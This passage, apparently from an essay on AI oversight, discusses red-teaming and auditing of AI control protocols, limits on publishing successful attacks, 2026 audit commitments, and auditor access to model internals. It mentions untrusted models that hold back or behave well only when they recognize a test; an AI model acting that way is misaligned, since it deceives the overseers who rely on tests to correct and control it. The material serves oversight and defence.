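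Tests can themselves cause damage. After the July incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations. Before it resumed most of its testing, the institute tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Red teams for control protocols can usually avoid this danger by working in an isolated copy of the company's systems, with harmless stand-ins for real damage.

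Carlini and colleagues want researchers to release their code and models so that others can find mistakes, and errors in the aggregation literature were corrected largely because attackers could examine the defenses. Publishing a detailed description of a successful attack on a control protocol is riskier, because it may end up in the training data of the next untrusted model. A sensible compromise is to publish the claim, the success rates and how much effort the red team spent, and to give working attacks only to auditors and to other developers who use similar protocols. Outsiders would then have to take more on trust, which makes the choice of auditor important.

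### What auditors could ask for

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their technical controls in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

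Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory, under a law that the governor signed in July (Northern Public Radio, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) describes the requirement as an annual independent audit of the safety practices around frontier models.

An auditor who only reads a company's test report will be in much the same position as the referees of the Krum paper, none of whom asked for a different attack. To do better, auditors could ask for:

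- the written claim about each protocol, with a list of every change since the last test
- results at each level of knowledge, together with the no-defense baseline and the number of refusals
- a log of all attacks, including the abandoned ones, and the reason the red team stopped
- permission to run their own red team after the blue team's last change
- permission to add harmless examples of sabotage to the live review queue without telling the reviewers

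Auditors would also need access to the untrusted model's internals to judge whether it held back. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates frontier models, argues that outside evaluators need such access because a deceptive model that recognizes a test could behave well until deployment. Developers may be reluctant to grant this access because it could expose trade secrets. An auditor without it should say so in the audit report and treat the red team's success rate as a minimum.
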